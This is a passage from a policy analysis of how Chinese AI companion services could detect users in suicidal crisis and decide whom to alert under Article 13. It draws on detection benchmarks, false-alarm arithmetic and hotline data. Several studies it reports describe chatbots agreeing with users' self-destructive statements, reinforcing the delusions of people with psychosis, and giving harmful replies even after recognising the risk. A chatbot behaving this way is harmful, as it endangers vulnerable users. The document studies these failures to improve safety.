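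Before launch, providers could test for this by running simulated conversations like those of Liao and colleagues and counting how often the companion agrees with statements such as "everyone would be better off without me". A regulator could ask for the results under Article 10, without any new rule.

For real users, the evidence of what harmed them is in the chat logs. Mathias Habib's father speaks of "a few conversations" over three months, while one of the family's lawyers describes months of philosophical conversations. If there were only a few, it would be easier to find particular replies that harmed him, whereas months of them would suggest a problem with the product's design.

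## Can a chatbot recognise a user in crisis?

Article 13 protects a user only if the provider notices that the user is in danger. Current software usually detects when someone says plainly that they want to die, but it does much worse when people hint at suicide or mention their troubles in passing over a long conversation. Because few users are in crisis at any one time, even an accurate detector can raise far more false alarms than correct ones.

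Researchers mostly describe detectors by their recall and precision. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of people in crisis whom the detector flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The F1 score combines the two on a scale from 0 to 1 and is high only when both are high.

### How detection works

The simplest detector is a program that flags any message containing a listed keyword, such as "suicide". This takes little computing power and is easy for an inspector to check, but the same word can mean very different things. *SuiChat-CN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from Chinese group chats on Telegram. One user wrote about dying and suicide after losing a game, and psychologists judged the risk low. Another wrote about wanting to "leave", and they judged the risk high because the surrounding messages described life as meaningless.

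Wang and colleagues compiled a list of 3,508 expressions, including abbreviations, homophones and slang. In 37.6% of the high-risk excerpts, they found only indirect expressions, which a list of obvious words would miss. They based that figure on a list of only 52 explicit terms, so a fuller list would have caught some of these cases. They also used listed expressions to find the excerpts, so their data leave out anyone who used none of them.

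A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. *PsyGUARD* (2024), for instance, describes a Chinese system for text-based counselling and its 15,010 labelled texts, with categories for suicidal thoughts or actions, self-harm, harm to others and abuse. A classifier needs little enough computing power to run on every message, and the provider can choose the confidence level that triggers an alert. Setting that threshold is difficult. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that its systems had let through content they should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious it was.

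Providers can also have the conversation read by a second language model that plays no character and only assesses the risk. OpenAI began sending some chats with signs of acute distress to slower "reasoning" models in 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Something still has to detect the distress first.

A second model's accuracy depends heavily on its instructions. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a model to classify doubtful texts as suicidal and lists chronic stress among the signs. This should catch more people at risk, but it will also flag many who are merely overworked. A provider should therefore test a model against human judgement before relying on it. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) compared candidate models with human experts on 206 user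 inputs and used the most reliable model to label the rest.

The newest method gathers signals over many sessions. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs written by a specially trained model. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's own tests across several conversations, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39%. OpenAI gives no starting rate, so the figure doesn't show how often ChatGPT still failed. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors. A wrong note could affect how ChatGPT treats a user for weeks.

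Companion apps are well suited to this method because many already remember what users tell them. But records of someone's worst moments are very sensitive, and Article 13 requires providers to protect privacy while they look for risks. A Chinese provider would need to limit who can read these records and how long it keeps them.

### Tests on Chinese hotline calls

The best Chinese evidence comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models in Crisis Detection* (Deng, Rao and colleagues, 2025). It introduces PsyCrisisBench, a test built from 540 calls to the Hangzhou Psychological Assistance Hotline in 2023. Half the calls were high-risk, and the other half were similar calls that were not. The researchers had 64 language models read the transcripts and answer four yes-or-no questions about each caller. Two trained hotline operators answered the same questions, each taking half the transcripts.

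| Question | Best model | Its F1 score | Operators' F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the caller show signs of depression? | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.709 | 0.729 |
| Does the caller have suicidal thoughts? | Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro | 0.880 | 0.910 |
| Does the caller have a suicide plan? | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.779 | 0.772 |
| Is the caller at high risk? | QwQ-32B | 0.907 | 0.897 |

The best models roughly matched the operators, and two of them, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's QwQ, were Chinese. A small company would not need a huge model. After training on 520 calls from the previous year, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.893 on detecting suicidal thoughts and 0.886 on detecting high risk. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

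However, the test is easier than a companion app's task. People who phone a crisis line expect to talk about their distress, and the operators assess suicide risk during the call, so a transcript often contains a direct question and an answer. The average call lasted 33 minutes, so the models had plenty of text to work with. A companion app may have to detect a crisis from only a few remarks between jokes and role play.

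Deng and colleagues suspect that models did worst on depression partly because a transcript loses the caller's tone of voice. Later work on the same hotline suggests that this loss matters little for detecting suicide risk. In *Automating multi-label crisis detection in psychological support hotlines with pre-trained models* (2026), Rao, Deng and colleagues gave their classifiers both the recordings and the transcripts of 1,057 calls. Adding the recordings did not significantly improve on the transcripts alone, so a text-only companion is probably not at a great disadvantage.

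Models scored lower on the group chats. Wang and colleagues asked more than 40 language models to sort excerpts into six categories, from no risk to encouraging someone else's suicide. Given a few examples, the ByteDance model Seed-OSS-36B scored 77.3 out of 100 on an average F1 measure. Its score fell to 71.3 when it saw only the suspicious message, without the surrounding chat. The effect of context varied between models, though the researchers call it essential. Without it, GPT-5 lost about three points and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 gained about one. These scores aren't directly comparable with the hotline results, because sorting into six categories is harder than answering a yes-or-no question.

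### Veiled statements

Chatbots are much worse at recognising a crisis when users express it indirectly. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) summarises a 2025 test by Li and colleagues in which the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit suicidal statements but only 51.9% of implicit ones.

In a 2026 study, Wei and colleagues hid culturally specific warning signs, such as a plan to visit a place known for suicides, in 15-turn conversations. GPT-4o mini mentioned the risk in 5.6% of its responses, GPT-4o in 8.3% and GPT-5 in 41.7%. Newer models evidently pick up more of these hints, though GPT-5 still missed most of them.

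*CRADLE Bench* (2025), a clinician-annotated test, separates active suicidal thoughts from passive ones, such as wishing not to wake up. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B found 96% of current active thoughts but only 71% of passive ones. The smaller Qwen3-8B found only 56% of the current active thoughts, though it had higher precision, the share of flags that are correct (88% against 73%). A provider that looked only at precision would choose the smaller model and miss almost half of the current active thoughts.

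### Long conversations

Peart and colleagues tested whether a model responds as well when a user reveals distress gradually as when the user reveals it all at once. With three community mental-health support workers, they wrote nine scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse, at three levels of severity. In each scenario, a user asked for help with everyday tasks, such as cooking or answering a friend. The user also mentioned five worrying details, either all in the last of 21 messages or one at a time from the first message to the last. The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations, including controls without any worrying details.

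The support workers decided how strongly a chatbot should respond in each scenario. In most cases they wanted more than a gentle suggestion to seek support. The table shows how often six models met the workers' standard and how often they made at least a gentle suggestion.

| Model | Met the standard: details together | Met the standard: details spread out | Suggested support: details together | Suggested support: details spread out |
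|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 100% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 100% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 96% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 100% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 94% | 57% |

The last two columns matter more for the lower level of Article 13, because encouraging a user to seek help is close to gently suggesting support. By that measure, DeepSeek V4, the only Chinese model in the test, failed in about a third of the conversations where the details came out gradually. The support workers expected much the same replies whatever the timing, so weaker evidence does not justify the weaker replies.

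The study is a limited test of detection. It measured what the models wrote, and a model may detect distress without mentioning it. The conversations were in English, and the researchers tested the models without the extra safety systems a finished product would have. Some of the milder details, such as sleeping badly, might not count as extreme emotion. Still, the contrast between the two conditions is strong evidence that single-message tests make models look safer than they are.

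Conversation length by itself also seems to make detection less reliable. In the preregistered study *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) inserted statements with and without suicidal thoughts into real therapy transcripts, after up to 200 turns. The models flagged suicidal statements less reliably the later they appeared. Conversations with a companion chatbot can run far beyond 200 turns, so a provider may do better to have its detector read recent sections separately and keep a short record of earlier warning signs.

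### The *Nature Medicine* audit

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) examines how a chatbot's behaviour changes as it talks to a vulnerable person. In its audit, SIM-VAIL, one language model plays the user and another scores the chatbot's replies. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and was given one of six goals, such as reassurance, emotional dependence or help with a risky action. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations three times on nine chatbots, which gave 810 conversations of up to ten turns.

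Concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on, most steeply with users who had mania or psychosis. The worst results came when ordinary support worsened the user's particular problem. For example, agreeing with someone is usually kind, but it can strengthen the false beliefs of a person with psychosis. The researchers could reduce later risk by intervening when it began to rise, which is a good reason to track whether risk is rising or falling.

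The simulated user tried to provoke failures and could end the conversation once it succeeded. The results therefore describe hard cases, and the stopping rule may explain part of the rise over time. The audit included no Chinese models, and most of the companies it covered have since released newer models. Within the model families tested, newer versions generally behaved better, except Grok's.

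The audit also shows how hard it is to define what makes a detector accurate. When two clinicians rated the same exchange for concerning behaviour, their scores correlated at only 0.41 (1 is perfect agreement). The scoring model agreed with individual clinicians slightly better, at 0.49. If trained clinicians differ this much, a provider and an inspector could easily disagree about whether a user had shown extreme emotion.

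### Companion apps and general assistants

In the Singapore tests by Liao and colleagues, companion apps fully recognised the risk in 49.4% of conversations about suicidal thoughts and explicit plans, compared with 92.7% for general assistants. Full recognition required most of a chatbot's replies to match the seriousness of what the user had said.

The three Character.AI characters did worse when the danger was greater. They fully recognised the risk in 61.7% to 88.3% of conversations about suicidal thoughts, but in only 16.7% to 28.3% of those about a suicide plan. The scoring may explain part of this drop, because a chatbot that missed a single statement of a plan could not receive full marks. The result is still worrying for Article 13, because a plan should move the provider from soothing the user to contacting someone.

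Recognition also didn't guarantee a safe reply. Grok 4.3 recognised the risk in 85.0% of conversations, yet it had the worst record of harmful replies among the general assistants. A provider therefore shouldn't rely on the companion alone both to recognise a crisis and to respond safely. If a separate detector finds a crisis, the provider can replace the companion's reply with one from a safer model, or at least give the companion stricter instructions.

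None of these studies tested a Chinese companion app. Results from elsewhere can't fully show how one would perform, because a good reply depends partly on local services. *DistressBench* (2026), for example, assumes American crisis services and warns against treating its scores as evidence of safety in other places.

### Why most alerts would be wrong

Suppose a companion service has 1,000,000 users, 0.15% of whom are in crisis. Its detector flags 90% of users in crisis (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 99% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

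- Of the 1,500 people in crisis, the detector flags 1,350 and misses 150.
- Of the other 998,500 users, it wrongly flags 1%, or 9,985.
- It therefore raises 11,335 alerts, and about 12% of them are correct.

Most of the alerts are false because so few users are in crisis, not because the detector is bad. A 1% error rate among the other users produces more alerts than there are real crises. The result depends heavily on the share of users in crisis and on the specificity, as the table shows for the same million users and 90% sensitivity.

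| Users in crisis | Specificity | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015% | 99% | 135 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.15% | 95% | 1,350 | 49,925 | 3% |
| 0.15% | 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 0.15% | 99.9% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |
| 1.5% | 99% | 13,500 | 9,850 | 58% |

A specificity of 99% may be optimistic. Rao and colleagues simulated a realistic mix of hotline calls, in which about 1.5% were high-risk. Their classifier found 78.75% of the high-risk calls and classified 78.67% of all calls correctly. These figures imply that only about 5% of its alerts would be right. They still consider the classifier useful for deciding which calls are urgent. That is reasonable for a hotline, where someone is already talking to the caller and a false alert takes only some attention.

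At the same accuracy, a companion service with a million users, 0.15% of them in crisis, would get about 1,200 correct alerts and 213,000 false ones. The classifier was built for whole phone calls and might do better or worse on chats, but no provider could phone that many families.

The calculation above applies the 1% error rate to each user. If a detector instead wrongly flagged 1% of individual messages, and the errors were independent, a user who sent 100 harmless messages would have a 63% chance of at least one false alert. The true figure would probably be lower, because errors in real conversations tend to cluster. Still, a provider that screens every message needs a much lower error rate per message than per user.

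### Where the 0.15% comes from

The figure matches an estimate in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The company estimated that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

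The 0.15% is therefore not the share of ChatGPT users who are suicidal. It leaves out suicidal users who only hint at suicide or never mention it, and it may include people whose words misled OpenAI's detection system. OpenAI acknowledges the risk of false alarms and compares its task to testing for a rare disease. It calls the estimate initial and says it could change significantly, because small differences in method have a large effect when events are this rare.

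The share of users in crisis could be quite different on Chinese companion services. Many people use ChatGPT only for work or study, while a companion app attracts people who want to talk about their feelings, so a larger share may be in crisis. But many also come for romance or adventure stories, in which a character may threaten to die without the user being in any danger. Such stories would add false alerts.

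Article 13 also covers more than OpenAI measured. Its higher level includes self-harm without suicidal intent and major property loss, and its lower level includes any extreme emotion. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and some of these users may also be in the 0.15%. A Chinese provider would have to measure its own rate, preferably by having trained staff review a random sample of conversations with users' names removed. If it counted only the conversations its detector flagged, it would not know how many crises the detector missed.

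### How far the two levels help

The two levels of Article 13 make false alerts much less harmful. If the companion mistakes a tired user for one in crisis and asks whether she has a friend to talk to, she can say she is fine and carry on. A mistaken call to her mother is far more serious because it reveals something private and can't be undone. A provider can therefore set a low threshold for soothing replies, accepting that thousands will be unnecessary, and a high threshold for contacting anyone.

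The wording of Article 13 supports this approach, since the higher level applies only when the user clearly shows the danger. Models are also best at detecting explicit statements.

A second check can reduce the false alerts further. Suppose another model rereads the 11,335 flagged conversations, keeps 90% of the correct alerts and removes 95% of the false ones. That leaves 1,215 correct alerts and about 500 false ones, so 71% of the remaining alerts are correct. But the service misses another 135 people in crisis, bringing the total missed to 285.

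These numbers hold only if the two models make different mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that models from similar families tended to agree when labelling suicide risk. A second model from the same company may therefore repeat the first model's errors, so a provider would do better to choose one from a different developer.

When a user hints at suicide, the companion can also ask about it directly and get a clear answer. Scripted tests such as the one by Peart and colleagues can't measure this benefit, because the simulated user doesn't respond to the model's questions. Asking won't help with someone who denies the danger, but it does much less harm than a mistaken call and fits the soothing reply that Article 13 already requires.

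The main weakness is in telling the two levels apart. On the hotline transcripts, models were worse at identifying a suicide plan (0.779) than suicidal thoughts (0.880), yet a plan often separates the two levels. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) found that less severe suicidal thoughts were harder to distinguish than high-risk ones. The evidence comes from another language and a different kind of service, but it suggests that a detector will be least reliable for people near the boundary between the levels. A mistake there means either making an unnecessary call or sending only a soothing message to someone who needed more help.

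Soothing replies can also be harmful if they are frequent or clumsy. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that one open model, OLMo-2-32b, became less likely to invite a user to continue as the user disclosed more. After seven turns, it was only 16% as likely to do so as on the first turn. Users who get this kind of response whenever they sound sad may learn to avoid the words that trigger it, which would make a real crisis harder to detect.

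For minors, even the lower level may involve a guardian. If a provider alerts guardians whenever it detects extreme emotion in a minor, every false alarm will reach them. A provider could avoid most of these mistaken alerts by requiring stronger evidence for an alert than for a soothing reply.

The property trigger needs separate testing. None of the studies above measured whether a model can tell a major financial loss from an ordinary complaint about money, and a suicide-risk detector would miss a cheerful user who is being defrauded.

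## Who should be brought in: staff, family or a hotline?

A provider that believes a user is about to attempt suicide can have an employee join the conversation, call someone the user knows, or direct the user to a crisis line. The draft required providers to do the first two. Article 13 of the Measures requires only the call, and the Measures do not name a hotline. Most of the research on these choices comes from clinics, schools and telephone crisis lines, so it applies only partly to chatbots.

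### The case for human takeover

*深夜来电最危险* (2025), a report in the Fujian press, describes a woman in Fuzhou who called the 12356 hotline one night after swallowing a large amount of psychiatric medication. She refused to say where she was, name any relative or call an ambulance. When the call cut off, the operator gave the police her likely area and kept calling back. Rescuers found the woman before morning, and she survived. The operator added something a person can offer in a crisis by judging that the danger was real and getting other people to act. Newspapers rarely write about the calls that end badly, so the story doesn't show how often this works.

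American call records suggest that crisis-line counsellors can often get suicidal callers to help keep themselves safe. Gould and colleagues (2016) studied 491 counsellor reports on callers at imminent risk of suicide. By the counsellors' own accounts, callers cooperated in about three-quarters of the calls, and counsellors sent emergency services without the caller's agreement in about a quarter.

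The best general assistants already write good replies to people with a suicide plan. Human takeover is now easier to justify as a way to decide whether to call someone and to make sure somebody follows up than as a way to improve the reply.

### Why the regulators may have dropped it

The regulators do not appear to have publicly explained why they removed the takeover requirement. 段 and colleagues describe the final duties without discussing takeover. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* groups the removal with other relaxed requirements and sees "a more pragmatic approach", but this is the newsletter's own interpretation. While the draft was open for comment, the lawyer Zhao Wenya said in Sixth Tone's *China Drafts Rules to Regulate AI ‘Boyfriends’ and ‘Girlfriends’* that its safety duties were "very strict" and hard to carry out, giving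 the recognition of suicidal intent as an example.

Cost is one possible reason, and it can be roughly estimated. The million-user service in the previous section's example had 11,335 alerts, or 1,714 after a second model checked them. Suppose these are weekly figures, and each staff member spends 24 hours a week on alerts and the rest of their working hours on notes, breaks and training.

Conversations could vary widely in length. 孙 (2026) reports in *内蒙古团委开通“12355中高考心理减压专线”* that calls to Inner Mongolia's 12355 line, a general helpline for young people, averaged 10.91 minutes between January 2025 and early June 2026. The Hangzhou crisis calls that Deng and colleagues studied averaged 33 minutes. The table gives the number of full-time staff, rounded up, and includes a cheaper option in which an employee spends five minutes reading the flagged chat but doesn't join it.

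| Alerts per week | Five-minute check | 11-minute conversation | 33-minute conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,335 (no second check) | 40 | 87 | 260 |
| 1,714 (after a second check) | 6 | 14 | 40 |

ByteDance's Maoxiang had 4.7 million monthly users in December 2025, according to Sixth Tone. At the same rates and with 33-minute conversations, it would need about 185 staff with the second check and about 1,220 without it. Both numbers are probably too high, because fewer people use an app in a given week than in a month. A company of ByteDance's size could afford 185 people, but 1,220 would be much harder, so the cost of takeover depends heavily on how good the detector is.

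A small provider needs at least four full-time employees to keep one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week, even if no user is ever in crisis. A service with 100,000 users would have about 171 alerts a week after the second check. At 33 minutes each, the conversations would take 94 hours and keep one person busy 56% of the time. If alerts arrived at random, more than half of the users in crisis would have to wait, and the provider would need a second person on every shift to cut that share to about 12%. Small providers could share a team, but Article 16 would require them to get users' clear agreement before passing their chats to another company.

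### Training and privacy

The draft did not say what qualifications the person taking over should have, so a company could use its existing content moderators, which would be the easiest option. 南方网's *听见您的心声，广东12356心理援助热线月均有效来电4.5万余通* (2026) reports that operators on Guangdong's 12356 line need a relevant professional background, pass an assessment before they start and receive supervision afterwards.

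There is good evidence that a counsellor's training affects callers. Gould and colleagues (2013) studied 17 American crisis centres that introduced a suicide-intervention course at different times, in random order. Across 1,507 monitored calls, callers seemed less depressed, less suicidal and less overwhelmed by the end if their counsellor had taken the course than if not. Both groups in the trial were crisis counsellors, so an untrained moderator might well do worse than either.

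Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger's arrival could make a crisis worse seems sound, although nobody appears to have tested it on a companion app. An employee could avoid the shock by writing as the character, but that would deceive the user and contradict Article 18, which requires providers to tell users they are dealing with AI and not a person. A better design would have the companion ask, "Would you like to talk to someone on our team?" Users who accepted would know who was reading, and those who refused would be no worse off than under Article 13, which doesn't require the offer.

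### The case for calling family

A relative may be able to go to the user's home, take away pills and stay until morning, which neither a chatbot nor an employee in another city can do. In the Fuzhou case, the operator had no relative to call. An emergency contact collected at registration would have given her someone to call.

Parents may also not know that anything is wrong. In 人民日报's *15岁女生因情绪问题就医，反复提到“至关重要的朋友”，竟然是AI？* (2026), Sun Hongyan, who led the 2025 survey of schoolchildren, says about 80% of parents reported talking with their child that day, but only about 20% of the children agreed. The article also describes a 15-year-old girl in treatment at Beijing Anding Hospital who kept mentioning a vitally important friend. Her doctor had to ask repeatedly before learning that the friend was an AI.

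In the most encouraging trial of involving other people, the patients chose who would help them. King and colleagues (2019) followed up 448 American teenagers who had been hospitalized for suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt. Half had received only the usual care. The other half had also named adults they trusted, and staff taught those adults how to help and phoned them every week for three months. Eleven to 14 years later, 13 of the 225 teenagers in the usual-care group had died from any cause, compared with 2 of the 223 in the other group.

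The size of the effect is very uncertain because there were so few deaths, and the original trial was not designed to measure mortality. The adults also had months of support, while an emergency contact under Article 13 may get one unexpected phone call. The trial is better evidence for letting users choose the contact and telling that person what to do than for the call alone.

### Will users hide their distress?

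Some people confide in a chatbot because they don't want their family to know. *AI陪伴：懂你也可能坑你* (2026), an article in Workers' Daily (工人日报), quotes a final-year student who had sent out dozens of CVs and got two interviews. He told the AI about his anxiety but kept most of it from his parents, who were "more anxious" than he was. The article cites a survey by a Fudan University institute and others in which 13.5% of young internet users confided in AI characters and 10.4% in parents or relatives. The gap is small, and the survey didn't cover what they would do if the app could phone their family.

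Research on doctors comes closer to that question. Ford and colleagues (1997) had 562 pupils at three Californian high schools listen to a recorded appointment, and chance decided which version each pupil heard. When the doctor promised confidentiality, 46.5% of the pupils were willing to talk about sex, drugs and mental health, compared with 39% when the doctor didn't mention it. The promise also affected whether they would come back:

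| What the doctor said about confidentiality | Pupils willing to return |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% |
| Confidential, with exceptions | 62% |
| Confidential, without exceptions | 72% |

Mentioning the exceptions put some pupils off, but an honest, limited promise of confidentiality still did better than saying nothing about it. A provider should therefore tell users plainly when it would and would not call someone. But the pupils were imagining an appointment, and few of them would have been suicidal at the time. A companion's users also have far more private conversations with it than a patient has with a doctor.

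Compulsory notification may put more people off seeking help. Reddy and colleagues (2002) asked 950 girls under 18 at family-planning clinics in Wisconsin what they would do if the clinic had to tell their parents that they wanted contraceptives. Fifty-nine percent said they would stop using some or all of the clinics' sexual health services, or delay tests or treatment for infections. The girls were only predicting what they would do, and many parents would disapprove of contraceptives, so the share could be quite different for suicidal thoughts. But a girl who expects her parents to react angrily to suicidal thoughts as well has the same reason to keep quiet.

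Article 13 limits this problem by reserving the call for clear and serious danger, but users may not know what qualifies. Someone who had to give her mother's phone number at registration may assume that any sad message will trigger a call.

### When the guardian is the danger

Angelakis and colleagues (2019) combined 68 studies and found that adults who had suffered sexual, physical or emotional abuse as children were roughly two to three times as likely to have attempted suicide. Some abusers are parents, so a service that must always call the guardian will sometimes inform the person the child is afraid of, and this will happen more often with suicidal children than with children in general.

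Chinese hotline data also suggest that family trouble is common among people who seek help. 南方网 reports that relationship and family problems, together with mental-health difficulties, accounted for more than 60% of requests to Guangdong's 12356 line in August 2026. The report gives no separate figure for family trouble, and most disputes at home involve no abuse. A mother who has just argued bitterly with her son may still be the right person to wake him up and take him to hospital.

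Article 13 probably allows a provider to ask every minor at registration for a second adult contact, such as an aunt or a teacher, and to have an employee read the recent conversation before choosing which adult to call. If a child says that her father hits her, the provider could not justify calling him just because his number is first on the list. If it has no other adult to call, it would do better to call the police.

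### What school alerts show

American schools have used software for years to scan pupils' accounts for signs of self-harm and alert staff, who may then call parents. This practice is probably the closest large-scale precedent for Article 13. The Associated Press (2025) obtained records from Lawrence, Kansas, where a system called Gaggle flagged nearly 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, and more than 200 were false alarms over homework. Staff checked the alerts first, which must have spared many parents a needless call.

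Monitoring can also change what pupils write. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights group, 58% of students agreed that they did not share their true thoughts online because they knew they were being watched. The effect could be larger on companion apps, which depend on people sharing those thoughts, than on school accounts, which are for schoolwork. But people who have come to rely on a companion may keep talking to it anyway.

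Nobody has good evidence on whether school alert systems prevent suicides, the outcome that matters most. RAND (2023), an American research institute, found little evidence on this question or on how accurate the systems were. Some schools can point to pupils who were reached in time after an alert. Without a comparison group, these cases can't show how many pupils would have got help anyway, or how many stopped writing about their feelings.

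### Parental alerts and trusted contacts in AI products

ChatGPT alerts parents to signs of acute distress if they have linked their account to their teenager's. In 2025, Character.AI instead used a weekly email that told parents how long their child had spent on the app and with which characters. The email didn't include the chats, so it could alert parents to heavy use but not to a crisis.

In May 2026, OpenAI extended its alerts to adult users. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets a user name one adult, who has a week to accept. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree the risk may be serious, the contact gets a short message.

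| | Article 13 | Trusted Contact |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | All users of human-like services | Adults who opt in |
| Contact's agreement | Not required | Required |
| Warning to the user | Not required | Before any notification |
| Human review | Not required | Every notification |
| Speed | "Promptly" | Review aimed at under an hour |
| What the contact learns | Not specified | That self-harm came up; no chat details |

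The contact receives an alert that the user "may be going through a difficult time" and a request to check in, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*. The alert also links to expert advice on how to have the conversation. This is much less than the weekly calls in the trial by King and colleagues, but more than the Measures require.

Most of these features would also be lawful in China, so a provider could copy them without waiting for a new rule. The warning is especially useful because the user can correct a false alarm or ring the contact first. But it might also lead someone determined to die to close the app and act sooner. An hour is a long time for a user who has everything ready, so a provider should handle explicit, immediate plans faster than vaguer ones.

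An optional scheme's biggest weakness is that it misses everyone who never signs up, including people with nobody to name. China's rule reaches more users, but some will enter a false number to get past the registration page. OpenAI's announcement gives no figures on how many people have named a contact, how many alerts were correct or what happened afterwards. Until a company publishes such results, the main evidence that choice makes people more willing to accept an alert is the studies of doctors and hospital patients.

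### The 12356 hotline

China replaced various local hotline numbers with 12356, which has worked in all 31 mainland provinces since 1 May 2025. Its nickname, the *meishir* ("it's nothing") line, is a pun on the missing digit 4. The network launched with more than 500 lines, over 1,000 operator seats and nearly 8,000 counsellors, according to *12356* (2025), a newspaper feature. That is about one seat for every 1.4 million people.

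Guangdong publishes the fullest figures. 南方网 reports that the province's hotline takes more than 45,000 calls a month with just over 330 counsellors, or about 136 calls each, and that nearly a fifth of callers are under 18. In August 2026, 15.8% of connected calls involved a risk of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. At that rate, the province would handle roughly 7,100 high-risk calls a month. The article gives the rate as about 6 calls in every 100, which must be a slip for 16, the number in the headline of 谢 (2026), *12356这条24小时心理援助热线背后*.

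The share of hotline calls counted as high-risk or crisis calls varies greatly between cities. Guangzhou's line has handled 64,000 high-risk calls out of 388,000 since 2007, or 16.5%, according to 黄 (2026), in *这条24小时服务的热线，接住了那些最绝望的时刻*. Shanghai's line recorded 246 crisis calls in its first 17,000, or 1.4%. The two cities probably count different things, since people in Shanghai are unlikely to be ten times safer. Shanghai may count only calls that needed an emergency response.

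Referrals from companion apps could seriously burden the 12356 network if the alerts are not filtered first. If every user behind the 1,714 weekly alerts in the example called the line, a service with a million users would add about 7,400 calls a month across the country. Guangdong alone takes six times as many. If the companion recommended the line after every unfiltered alert, the total could reach about 49,000 calls a month. Both figures are maximums, because most people would not call in practice.

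The hours could be a bigger problem than the load. *12356 set as hotline for distress calls* (Wang, 2024) reports that national rules require each city to have at least one line with two or more operators for 18 hours a day. Guangdong runs its hotline around the clock and passes calls to other cities when local operators are busy, but a user elsewhere might call at 4 a.m. and get no answer. A provider should find out which local lines close at night before its companion recommends them.

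Someone who has been typing to a virtual friend may also be reluctant to speak aloud, particularly with parents in the next room. Guangzhou's hotline offers counselling through the messaging service QQ and a WeChat mini-program (赵青, *广州这条心理援助热线下沉“粤心安”站点，提供免费心理服务*, 2026). The American 988 line, which has a network of more than 200 centres (KFF, *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows*, 2026), takes calls, texts and online chats nationwide. A companion that opened a text chat with a counsellor would make it easier for the user to get help than one that displayed a phone number.

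### Do crisis lines reduce suicidal distress?

Callers to hotlines usually feel better by the end of the call. Gould and colleagues (2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to eight American centres at the start and end of the call, and reached 380 of them again in the following weeks. Their intent to die fell during the call, and their hopelessness and psychological pain continued to fall afterwards. But people tend to call at their worst moment, and many would have felt somewhat better later without any help. The researchers also did not reach most of the callers again, and those callers may have fared differently.

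Hoffberg and colleagues (2020) reviewed 33 studies of crisis lines and found that most had a high risk of bias. Researchers can't ethically leave half the calls unanswered to create a comparison group. The Chinese evidence has the same weakness. Guangzhou's hotline reports that depressed mood eased in more than 70% of callers after counselling, but 赵青 gives no comparison group and doesn't say how many callers the follow-up missed. In China Daily (2025), a hospital vice-president describes a Beijing caller, anxious after family disputes and a change of surroundings, who felt much better after learning relaxation techniques. Her problem was far milder than those that trigger a call under Article 13.

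These callers had all already decided to ring, whereas a companion app's user has only seen a number on a screen. Jaroszewski and colleagues (2019) studied the step from seeing a referral to using it on Koko, an online peer-support service that used software to detect users in crisis. Some users received the ordinary referral, while others also answered a few questions about what might stop them from using it and saw replies to their worries. The second group was 23% more likely to report having used a crisis service. The trial relied on self-reports and didn't measure whether users became safer, but it is unusually close to what a companion app would do, since an app could easily ask users whether anything is putting them off calling.

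He Hongbo, who directs Guangdong's mental health centre, told 南方网 that the 12356 hotline offers emergency support but does not diagnose, prescribe or replace hospital treatment. Its operators can bring in other agencies when a caller is in danger. Dongguan has response teams at city and town level that work with the police and schools, while a companion app has no comparable team to send.

### How a provider could combine them

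A provider can't satisfy the duty to call someone by showing the user a hotline number. But it can show the number much earlier, when the user seems to be experiencing extreme emotion and it is too soon to call anyone.

When the user clearly describes a plan, an employee could read the flagged conversation while the companion keeps talking. The estimate above suggests that a service with a million users could do this with about six full-time staff, plus enough cover to staff every shift. The employee would decide whether the danger was real, whom to contact and how urgently, and would need much less counselling skill than someone who took over the chat.

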